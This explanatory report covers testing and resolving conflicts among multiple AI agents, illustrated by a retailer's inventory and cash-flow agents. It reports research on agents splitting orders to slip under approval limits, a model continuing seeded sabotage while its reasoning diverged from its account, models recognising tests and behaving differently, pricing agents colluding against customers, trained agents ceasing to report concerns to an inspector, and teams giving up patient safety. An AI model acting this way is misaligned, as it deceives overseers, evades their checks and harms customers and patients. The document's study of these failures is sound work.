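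Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, took the idea much further. They asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so, and then looked for a single scale of value, or utility, that would explain the choices. Because a model may answer differently when asked again, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The chance of choosing outcome X over outcome Y is then:

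P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1.0 for X and 0.5 for Y, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose X about 69% of the time. Fitting the scale means finding the averages and variances that best reproduce the observed choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted such a scale better. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that the lives of people from some countries were worth more than the lives of people from others.

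A deployer could use the method to quantify the priorities in an objective record. The inventory agent's record ranks filling orders above keeping stock costs low, but doesn't state how much extra cost filling an order is worth. Suppose the agent will tie up as much as an extra $400 to fill one more order, while the head of supply would stop at $50. Both follow the same ranking, but the agent will come into conflict with the cash-flow agent over far more orders than the head of supply would.

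The main objection is that abstract choices may not predict behavior. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent may express different values in a preference test from those it shows in real work, under time pressure and with complicated trade-offs. Choosing between A and B also requires no initiative. In *Worse Together*, most agents in large teams never acted. An agent could make the prosocial choice on every item of a questionnaire and still do nothing while the shared budget ran out.

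Anthropic tracks how well its models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour, and found a better match in Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview than in earlier models. But it measured the behaviour in simulated conversations, so the result shows that two kinds of test agree and may not apply to real work. Preference tests take only minutes, so they seem worth running, provided that the agent has the same prompt and tools as it will have in deployment. A worrying answer is a good reason to examine that agent more closely, but the other tests are still worth running if the answer is reassuring.

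### Four stages of testing

Deployers cannot rely on AI developers to have tested how agents interact. Anderson notes that, apart from some basic tests for Opus 5, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations do their own testing in stages, each of which exposes them to a little more harm if something goes wrong:

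1. **Simulation.** The agents face simplified problems of sharing, bargaining or coordination. Research games such as GovSim belong here.
2. **Sandbox.** The agents work under realistic constraints in a copy of the company's systems, cut off from the real ones.
3. **Pilot.** The agents do real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and more human oversight.
4. **Monitored deployment.** The agents do all the work, and people watch for known failures and have ways to discover new ones.

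Each stage checks the results of the one before. If the agents shared a budget without conflict in the sandbox but compete over it in the pilot, the company should find out why before going further. The pilot can also hide conflicts, because people who are watching closely may quietly settle disputes that the agents would later have to settle alone.

The reason for having several stages is that no single test is fully valid. Validity, as Reid and colleagues use the term, is about whether a test measures what it should and supports the conclusions people draw from it. They distinguish five kinds, which for the retailer raise these questions:

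| Kind of validity | Question for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the tests cover the circumstances that matter, including the week before the holiday sale? |
| Criterion | Do good results in the sandbox go with good results in the pilot? |
| Construct | Does the measure capture conflict? Counting friendly messages would not, because agents can be polite while undoing each other's orders. |
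| External | Will the agents behave in the same way with real suppliers and real money? |
| Consequential | What would it cost if the tests were wrong and the retailer relied on them? |

External validity is usually the hardest kind of validity to establish. An agent's greedy move in a prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of how it will negotiate over purchase orders. A more realistic simulation does not necessarily solve this problem, because it has more details to get wrong. A simulated retailer can closely resemble retailers in general but still differ from the one about to deploy the agents.

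### A test plan for the inventory and cash-flow agents

Reid and colleagues sketch a test for the two agents that ended up in conflict over $9,999 orders. The tester simulates several months of purchasing decisions and records each agent's performance on its own measure, along with the profit of the whole business. The length matters because the order-splitting came last in a series of responses by the agents to each other, and a one-week test would probably have ended before the splitting started.

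The table specifies the comparisons. The separate runs in its first row are an addition to their plan, and can be used to test the same question as a cell of the matrix, with behaviour as the evidence.

| What to log | What to compare it with | Sign of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's own success measure | The same agent's results when a fixed rule replaces the other agent | One agent does worse when the other is active |
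| Profit of the whole business | Profit when a single agent does both jobs | Both agents meet their targets while profit falls |
| Every change to a purchase order | The kinds of changes in the first few weeks | More split orders and "critical" labels, although stock and cash are steady |
| Time taken to resume normal ordering after a supplier fails | The time a single agent takes | Ordering stays erratic long after supplies return |
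| Share of orders filled and money tied up, each week | The best combinations that were possible that week | The agents could have filled more orders with less money tied up, week after week |

The last comparison is with the Pareto frontier, where neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. Suppose that in one week the agents fill 92% of orders with $80,000 tied up in stock, when better planning would have let them fill 95% with $65,000. This is worse for both agents than the better plan, so something is being wasted. Filling 97% with $80,000 tied up, by contrast, might reflect a deliberate choice to favour customers over cash. A tester can calculate the frontier in a simulation, where the demand is known, but nobody knows exactly what the best result would have been in a real business.

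Testers also need a way to decide which changes to an order are hostile. Reid and colleagues suggest having a language model label each change as collaborative, adversarial or an attempt to get around a policy. The model can be wrong, so people should label a sample themselves and check that the model agrees. They should repeat this check whenever the agents, their tasks or the model changes.

The agents' written reasoning is also worth logging, but it may not match what they do. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave models a history in which they had already begun to sabotage research. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its outward account disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If an inventory agent explains a $9,999 order as routine restocking, the tester should still check whether it placed another a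 minute later.

Finally, the tester should deliberately create the boundary conditions listed in the matrix. One run might require $40,000 of toys in a month when the stock target allows $25,000. Other runs could cut off the message channel, impose a deadline or add an agent that malfunctions. These conditions would take far too long to arise by chance in an ordinary simulation.

### What 120 runs without a conflict show

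Suppose the retailer runs its test 120 times, as many times as Anthropic ran the three-language migration with each model, and sees no conflict. The true rate could still be above zero. If a conflict has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing none in 120 runs is (1 − p)¹²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.025

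A rate above 2.5% would therefore have produced at least one conflict in more than 95% of such tests. When no conflicts occur, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately this upper limit. If the agents interact 10,000 times a day, the test leaves up to 250 conflicts a day reasonably possible, though the real number may be zero.

| Runs without a conflict | 95% upper bound | Conflicts this allows in 10,000 interactions |
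|---|---|---|
| 120 | 2.5% | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that each run is one interaction, independent of the others and typical of real use. A simulated quarter with thousands of purchase orders counts as one run, because later orders depend on earlier ones. If all 120 runs simulate an ordinary day, they provide almost no evidence about how the agents will behave during a holiday sale.

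Testing the dangerous circumstances separately is more efficient. Suppose that cash is short in 2% of interactions. A random sample of 120 would include only two or three of these on average, and has a 9% chance of including none. If the retailer instead runs all 120 tests with cash short and sees no conflict, the conflict rate when cash is short is at most about 2.5%. Conflicts caused by a cash shortage then occur in at most about five in 10,000 interactions (2.5% of 2%). The retailer still needs other tests for the remaining 98%, and it has to know roughly how often cash is short.

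All these figures are for the simulation. To account for differences from real use, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be small for a well-checked simulation of a constrained task and large for a complex task. With a factor of four, a simulated rate of 2.5% becomes 10%, or 1,000 conflicts a day. If the tests found no conflicts, multiplying the observed rate would still give zero, so the factor should apply to the upper bound instead.

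Engineers can base safety factors for bridges on long experience. Nobody has comparable experience with AI agents, so any factor used to scale up a simulation's conflict rate is a guess until a pilot provides a rate to compare it with. If conflicts occurred in 2% of sandbox runs and 6% of similar interactions in the pilot, a factor of less than three would have been too low. A factor can also correct only the frequency of problems that the simulation already contains. If the simulated finance director approves everything instantly, the simulation can't show what happens when the approval queue is full.

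### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that when it examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing that it is, and it might also wonder about tests while doing real work. It matters more whether the model can tell tests from real use. When UK AISI asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 could reliably distinguish the institute's own evaluations from real use.

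Training seems to increase models' awareness that they are being tested. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that the share of cases in which an OpenAI model showed signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions from the same training run. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI systems for deception, warns that a test-aware model capable of deception could look harmless in evaluations and act differently once deployed.

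Awareness of being tested can also make an agent behave worse in a test than it would in real use. Andon Labs points out that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in a simulation, and could excuse price-fixing on the grounds that no real people were affected. At other times, the same awareness made it cautious. It turned down one cartel as "risky and probably against the rules", whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. An agent that avoids collusion because it might be punished in the simulation could collude in a market where nobody seems to be checking.

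It is uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they are aware of being tested. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal representations of being in a test and saw only modest changes in its behaviour. This is reassuring for that model, but Mythos 5.2 and the other developers' models might respond differently. Most deployers cannot repeat the experiment, because it requires access to a model's internals. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should have such access.

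The retailer's 120 runs without a conflict put an upper limit of 2.5% on how often conflicts occur among agents that may suspect a test. That limit applies to real work only if the suspicion does not change how the agents behave. More runs would not help, since the agents could recognise all of them as tests. A safety factor would not help either if the agents cooperate whenever they think they are being watched.

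An agent that recognises a test may refrain from lying, collusion or sabotage, so test results are less trustworthy for these behaviours than for mistakes. An agent that pays for an order before reading its messages, or crowds onto the same server as the other agents, would probably do the same in a test it recognised.

More realistic tests help somewhat. Anthropic seeded some of its tests with transcripts of real coding sessions and ran them in a working software environment, and Opus 4.8 was less able to tell these tests from real use than fully simulated ones. The retailer could similarly replay last December's orders, with the real supplier names and mistakes, in a copy of its purchasing system. But the strongest evidence about collusion or deception will have to come from the pilot and from monitoring, which involve real orders. The retailer should therefore start with low spending limits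 and raise them only as that evidence accumulates, even if earlier tests found no problems.

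## Deciding what to do about each conflict or alignment

After a test confirms a conflict, the retailer can change its agents' objectives, what they share, or who decides when they disagree. As a last resort, it can leave out one of the agents.

### Changing the objectives

Rewriting an objective is often the easiest remedy, since it may take only a new line in a prompt. It suits conflicts caused by careless wording. If the cash-flow agent's monthly stock target exists only so that the retailer can pay its bills, the finance director could replace it with a minimum bank balance, which would let the retailer stock more toys when it has plenty of cash. Somebody then has to recheck the agent's row and column of the matrix, because the new objective may conflict with a different agent's. Rewriting fails if the agent's training inclines it towards something else, or if the principals want incompatible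 things, such as when one wants a backend written in Rust and another wants the same backend written in Go.

Ranking two objectives keeps both and determines which takes priority when they conflict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends explicit priority rules for each type of task, and warns that unstated conflicts between roles lead to contradictory outputs or infinite loops. But under a ranking, the lower-ranked agent loses every conflict, even when it has far more at stake.

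An arbitrary ranking may also be worse than letting the agents decide for themselves who gives way. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) compared two ways of resolving conflicts when agents went for the same goal: a fixed rule that favoured the agent with the lowest number, and letting the language models choose who should give way, without discussion. With all seven models, teams finished sooner on average when the models chose, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps on tasks where the best possible assignment took about 13. But two of the models still did worse than a simple program that used no language model. The fixed rule ignored how much each agent had to gain, so the comparison with it is only weak evidence against a ranking that a manager has thought about.

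Without a rule for handling conflicts, whichever agent acts first usually wins. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) points out that the order of requests can change which agent gets access even if the agents' intentions stay the same. Rejecting every conflicting request avoids this but may block useful work.

### Changing what the agents share

Giving each agent its own budget, server or files prevents conflicts over them, but leaves some of these resources idle. If the retailer divided its 100 units of computing equally between three agents, each would get 33. Each agent needs 40 on the Monday before the holiday sale, so 33 would be too little that day, but it would be more than enough on most other days.

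Separation can also reduce cooperation. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in a shared repository. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agents' changes often conflicted, and few reached the main version. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes reached the main version, but only because the agents hardly touched one another's files. Sonnet 5 was the only model whose agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes into the main version.

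Some things can't be divided, such as the last seat on a flight. Others are easier to ration, by quota or price, than to divide permanently. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent up to 30 requests a second, and in one run 2.4 million requests led to only 117 accepted jobs. A quota on requests would probably have prevented this.

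A price is more flexible than a quota because an agent with an urgent job can pay for more. But a price works only if the agent's objective includes the cost. An agent whose only aim is to fill every order will pay any price it can afford.

### Two remedies for the holiday toys

The inventory agent would order another $15,000 of toys for the holidays, but that would break the cash-flow agent's target. Suppose the toys come in three batches of $5,000, which would earn $3,500, $2,000 and $500 in profit before borrowing costs. Borrowing for one batch normally costs about $170, but $1,000 if the retailer is close to its credit limit. All these figures are invented.

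One remedy is to rank the objectives. If the chief operating officer decides that filling orders comes first in December, the inventory agent buys all three batches. Another is to put a price on borrowing. The finance director charges the inventory agent for borrowing and changes its success measure to profit after that charge, so the agent buys a batch only if the profit exceeds the charge.

| Rule | Extra profit when borrowing is cheap | Extra profit when borrowing is expensive |
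|---|---|---|
| Keep the stock target | $0 (no batches) | $0 (no batches) |
| Filling orders comes first | $5,500 (three batches) | $3,000 (three batches) |
| Charge for borrowing | $5,500 (three batches) | $3,500 (two batches) |

When borrowing is expensive, the price leaves the retailer $500 better off than the ranking does, but only if the finance director keeps the price up to date. If it stays at $170, the agent buys all three batches and the advantage is lost. With only $500 at stake, the retailer may reasonably prefer the ranking because it is simpler. Under either rule, the retailer also has to change the cash-flow agent's target, or that agent will keep delaying the orders.

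Neither remedy corrects a bad forecast. If demand is weak and the extra toys lose $2,000, buying all of them with cheap borrowing costs the retailer $2,500 in total, and the old target would have been better. Buying all three batches still has the better expected result unless the chance of weak demand is above about 69%.

### Changing who decides

A coordinator receives competing requests and makes one decision. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026) describes one for electricity grids. Every application sends its preferred equipment settings to the coordinator, which sets the final values before any equipment changes. This lets different companies write applications that control the same devices. The coordinator adds some delay, and everything stops if it fails.

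The coordinator also needs real control. In Anthropic's game experiment, making one agent the CEO and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference. A lead agent did help with the shared token budget in *Worse Together*, though.

Merging two agents into one goes further. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao et al., 2026) tested this on 155 pairs of coding requests. In 85 pairs, the obvious ways to meet the two requests clashed, but a careful programmer could satisfy both. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent with both requests succeeded in 62% of these pairs, while two agents that each had one request and didn't know about the other succeeded in 16%. In the remaining pairs, which required the two pieces of code to work together, the figures were 86% and 57%.

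Taking turns was a fair compromise and succeeded in around half of cases. Telling an agent that another existed did not help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss while using more tokens. So not knowing about other agents was probably not the main obstacle, at least in these coding tasks.

Merging becomes impractical when thousands of people send requests, because a single agent has to read them all. It also leaves neither principal with an agent of their own. This matters little for the retailer, which could put one purchasing agent in charge of both stock and cash, but it would matter a great deal to two companies negotiating a contract.

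Another option is to require the agents to stop and ask a person, who may know things that aren't in any record. But if two agents disagree 20 times a day and each decision takes ten minutes, somebody spends over three hours a day settling disagreements. An overloaded manager may start approving requests without reading them. This option is therefore best reserved for rare or irreversible decisions, and enforced through permissions that the agents cannot get around by splitting an order into smaller ones.

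The remaining option is not to deploy one of the agents. Reid and colleagues treat whether to deploy as a choice to make for any proposed system. The retailer would lose whatever that agent would have contributed, but this may be less than it seems. For example, a weekly report to the finance director might do most of the cash-flow agent's job without delaying any orders.

### Why a shared reward is not enough

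Giving every agent the same reward, such as the company's profit, can avoid all this. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to run small organisations, with a CEO agent and up to eight specialists. All the agents learned from one collective reward, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. On a test of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% with eight specialists and 23.8% as a single agent. Across benchmarks, however, a single agent that could use as many tokens as the organisation achieved about four fifths of the gain, while taking about three times as long.

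When agents share a reward, it is unclear which of them earned it. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes this as a major obstacle to training teams. One solution is a difference reward, which pays each agent for its marginal contribution (*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, 2026). Suppose the inventory agent alone would add $9,000 to profit, the pricing agent alone would add $4,000, and both together add $10,000. The inventory agent gets $6,000, because the added profit would fall from $10,000 to $4,000 without it, and the pricing agent gets $1,000. These rewards total only $7,000 because the agents' contributions overlap.

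The Shapley value instead averages what each agent adds when it joins first and when it joins second. That gives the inventory agent $7,500 and the pricing agent $2,500, which add up to $10,000. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a method based on the Shapley value as the most principled of those it covers. But an exact calculation for ten agents requires the result for each of 1,024 possible groups, so developers have to estimate the value from a sample.

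Some agents may also do very little. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a pair of agents that solved mathematics problems, one planning and the other carrying out the steps. After training on a shared reward, the second agent often just copied or summarised the plan, and the pair's score fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

The training formula contributed to the problem, along with the shared reward. It divided the learning signal by the number of turns, so a success in four turns counted twice as much per turn as one in eight. An agent that adds nothing tends to shorten the conversation, so the formula favoured doing little. Instructions to contribute raised the score to 75.6, and a new training method that corrected the formula and gave credit for influence raised it to 78.4.

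Cooperating agents can still miscoordinate. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of cooperating coding agents succeeded in 25% of tasks, around 50% lower than one agent doing both parts. *AECP* (2026) summarises the benchmark's findings on why pairs failed: agents ignored what their partners told them, broke promises, or never exchanged the information they needed.

Training on a shared reward does not reliably fix this. Zarov and colleagues tested their model on a stag hunt, a game in which each of eight agents chooses between a safe payoff and a larger one that requires at least six to take part. During training, the share of agents taking part fell from 98% to 56%. The agents expressed more worry that others would not join, but they did not talk more about self-interest.

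The same training seems to have made agents less likely to involve people. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, at least one agent in every run early in training reported a concern to an independent inspector. Later, this happened in at most 7% of runs. No agent took control at any stage. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because it was not rewarded, but they did not test this. A deployer who relies on agents to stop and ask should check that they do.

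### Shared goals that nobody owns

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied how safety changes when agents work on a common project. They gave the same programming task to a single agent and to a team of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders among whom the manager divided the work. In the basic team, the agents could not message one another. The researchers tested five Claude models, using the same model for every agent in a team, and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

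In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost an average of at most $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program treated no one without sepsis. The agents therefore had to give up some safety or some savings.

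The teams gave up more safety. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but at most about 5 with the other two models. On another task, building a news recommender that attracted views without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A deployer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same model's results on another team task.

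Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents did 24 points better than teams, but only 4 points better after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had done these things. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them, so they cannot be sure of the cause. In the recommender task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap.

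They then tried to improve the teams by adding a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. They also tried a safety specification, which the project manager wrote and shared before dividing the work. The table shows the average improvement over the basic team, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis: cases caught | Recommender: articles free of misinformation |
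|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the specification together were the most reliable remedy. The lead alone was very effective for sepsis but made no clear difference for the recommender. The specification hardly affected how often agents tested the sepsis program but seems to have made them more cautious.

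Reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety also did not close the gap in the sepsis task, perhaps because each could still expect one of the other seven to act.

The results may not apply to other companies' models. The remedy is also designed to favour safety over cost, which seems right for sepsis but would be odd for a dispute over toys. The retailer could instead appoint a lead who is responsible for the whole business's profit and can change both agents' orders.

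### Conflicts worth keeping

A buyer's agent should seek a low price and a seller's agent a high one, because each represents somebody who would otherwise pay too much or receive too little. An auditor should not share the builder's target for releasing software on time, because it would then have a reason to overlook faults.

These conflicts still need limits. Suppose a product costs a seller $60 and is worth $100 to a buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, but if their agents each insist on the best possible price, there may be no sale. It would help to set a deadline after which the buyer and seller take over, and to ban lying and threats.

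An auditor should be able to read the code but not change it, so that a disagreement cannot turn into a series of reverts. It should get credit only for faults that somebody else confirms, or it will have a reason to invent faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends debate, a similar structure in which agents argue for different answers and a separate judge decides.

Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents that worked independently. But the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In the code that both the group and the independent agents searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token, so the experiment doesn't show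 that mutual criticism made the agents better at finding flaws.

### Alignment at customers' expense

Conflict is also useful between competing sellers. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and compete on price. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. In the simplest theory, they should undercut one another until almost no profit is left.

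When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents still colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

An example shows why matching is enough. Suppose four sellers buy an item for $10, charge $15 and divide 100 customers equally, so each makes $125. If one cuts its price to $14 and the others don't react, it gets every customer and makes $400. If the others match the cut at once, it makes only $100, so a seller that expects an immediate match has no reason to cut its price.

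Something similar seems to have happened at the German petrol stations in the study that Hammond and colleagues cite. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing software. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed suddenly in several ways. Most of these changes came in mid-2017, around the time the software became widely available. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways besides the software, they based their estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

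The full 2021 version by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) reports these effects on margins:

| Station or market | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Average adopting station | Up 0.8 cents per litre, about 9% |
| Station with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, about 38% |

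The 28% that Hammond and colleagues quote for two-station markets comes from an earlier version by Assad and the same co-authors. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the work in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* and put the average rise at about 15% and the rise where every station adopted at almost 40%. The notice for Ershov's talk at MSI (2024) gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. The size of the rise is therefore uncertain, but every version finds a substantial one where all competitors adopted.

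If the software only predicted demand better, a station should have benefited even when its competitor did not adopt it. The timing also points to collusion, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, perhaps because the algorithms needed time to learn. Stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a competitor's price cut with their own, but not more likely to follow a price rise. However, the researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies.

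Banning messages between competing agents is sensible but insufficient, since agents can learn to collude just by observing public prices. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them. A deployer can also run such a test by cutting a simulated competitor's price and checking whether its own agent retaliates to keep prices high. An agent that ignored competitors' prices would be safer, but could lose customers whenever a competitor has a sale. Passing the test doesn't settle whether the agent's pricing is legal. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that adopting pricing software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions, even if the algorithms learned to collude without communicating, but that existing law would cover an explicit agreement.

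### From type of pair to action

The table suggests where to start. If a mistake would be irreversible, a person should approve the action whichever row applies.

| Type of pair | First remedy to try | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| End states cannot both hold | Have a person choose between them | Do not deploy one of the agents |
| Compatible requests affect the same code | Give both requests to one agent | Have the agents take turns, then test the combined result |
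| Both need a resource that can be divided | Separate it if each share covers the busiest day | Set quotas, or prices if the agents' objectives include cost |
| Both need something that cannot be divided | Rank the agents by what is at stake | Have a coordinator or person decide each case |
| One agent harms the other as a side effect | Remove the permission or add a hard limit | Rewrite the harmful agent's objective |
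| Mixed motives under one owner | Charge each agent for the costs it causes | Merge the agents or name a lead for the overall result |
| Aligned, working on one project | Name a lead and write down the system-level goal | Give the whole project to one agent |
| Neutral | Leave them alone, but watch the boundary conditions | Treat them as competing for whatever they share |
| Deliberately opposed | Keep their rewards separate, limit their powers and name a judge | Have a person take over |
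| Aligned at outsiders' expense | Ban private messages and test how the agents react to price cuts | Do not let the agents set prices |

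## Comparing objectives across organisations and after deployment

The retailer can ask its finance director what the cash-flow agent is for, but it can't expect a supplier to be candid about its sales agent, and it may never hear that the supplier has changed that agent's instructions. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and agree on rules for it. In open environments, no one governs the whole system, and an agent may deal with others whose owners are unknown.

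### Who can find out, test and act

| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No one governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which objective records one can get | All of them | One's own, and whatever the agreement makes others disclose | One's own, and whatever others choose to publish |
| Who can test the agents together | The organisation | The participants, if the agreement provides for it | Nobody can test the whole, but each owner can test against imitations |
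| Who can act on a conflict | The organisation | Each participant for its own agent, and whoever runs the shared environment for all | Each owner, for its own agent only |

Federated governance can apply within a single business, because Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own authority as an organisation, even a team. If the retailer's supply and finance departments won't show each other their agents' prompts, they are in much the same position as two companies, except that they share a boss who can overrule them.

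Federated arrangements can work well. Reid and colleagues compare them to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared framework. An online marketplace can provide a shared framework for agents, since its operator sets the terms and can suspend an agent that breaks them. The terms need to define key words as well as set rules. A supplier's agent might use "deadline" to mean the day an order leaves the warehouse, while the retailer's agent uses it to mean the day the order arrives. The two could then agree on a date and the toys could still arrive late, even though both agents want them in the shop on time.

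In open environments, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any other agent may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative. They cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. An organisation can respond by restricting its agent's tools and tasks, or by dealing only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. These standards would depend on shared registers of identity and reputation, which are still immature.

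A deployer can't fill in a row of the comparison matrix for every unfamiliar agent. If it restricts its own agent, it can use one row for all of them and consider the worst that any of them could do with the access its agent provides. This is safe but pessimistic, because it also excludes agents whose objectives are compatible with the deployer's.

### What outsiders can learn about an agent

The A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol is a standard way for agents from different makers to find one another and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an agent card, which is the nearest thing to a public record of its objectives. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's required fields as the agent's name, description, version, capabilities, skills, and the ways to contact it and exchange data with it. The card has no field for an objective, a success measure or a ranking of priorities.

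The closest thing to a stated objective is the description, free text meant to help people and other agents understand the agent's purpose. The example given, "Agent that helps users with recipes and cooking," is enough for someone looking for a recipe, but it doesn't show whether the agent favours one brand's ingredients.

This gap follows from the protocol's aims. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the agents as "potentially opaque" and aims to let them work together without access to each other's internal state. Few companies would use a protocol that exposed their agents' instructions to competitors. The card can carry a digital signature, which helps show who issued it and that nobody has altered it, but not that its description is accurate. The protocol also allows extensions, so an industry could add fields for objectives. Companies could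 then compare declared objectives, but they would still have no proof that the agents pursue them.

Most agents may not have a card at all. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 entries for each. Only six agents supported A2A, all on platforms for businesses. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety. According to the index's website, only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

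An outsider may not know that it is dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents, and six identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Payment systems have begun to disclose when an agent is involved. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a merchant see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase.

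The Index is nearly a year old, so disclosure may have improved, and the researchers used public information without testing the agents. But developers can't disclose choices that their customers make. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of which can fully see the other's contribution. If the toy supplier built its sales agent on such a platform, the retailer wouldn't learn what the supplier had told the agent to achieve, even if the platform's maker published everything it knew.

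Legal duties don't fill this gap either. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of the intended purpose of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. But an intended purpose is a use, such as "negotiates orders with retailers", not a ranking of priorities. The detailed documentation is for regulators, and an agent that sells toys would probably not count as high-risk.

A contract is more practical, because it can require the other side to disclose information and take part in tests. The retailer could start with the parts of an objective record that a supplier has little reason to hide: a named contact, the agent's hard limits, its side effects, and what it does when another agent is in its way. It could also ask to be told when any of these change. The supplier will be much less willing to share its priorities and lowest price.

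### Why a stated objective may be false

Suppose the supplier makes a profit on a toy at any price above $9 and the retailer at any price below $14. Their agents each state a limit and split the difference. If both are honest, the price is $11.50 and each side gains $2.50. But the retailer's agent could claim it can't pay more than $10, and the supplier's agent could claim it can't accept less than $13. The table shows the retailer's gain on each toy, then the supplier's.

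| | Supplier's agent is honest | Supplier's agent claims $13 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's agent is honest | ($2.50, $2.50) | ($0.50, $4.50) |
| Retailer's agent claims $10 | ($4.50, $0.50) | ($0, $0) |

Each agent does better by misstating its limit if it expects the other to be honest. If both misstate their limits, no price seems to suit both, and the sale falls through.

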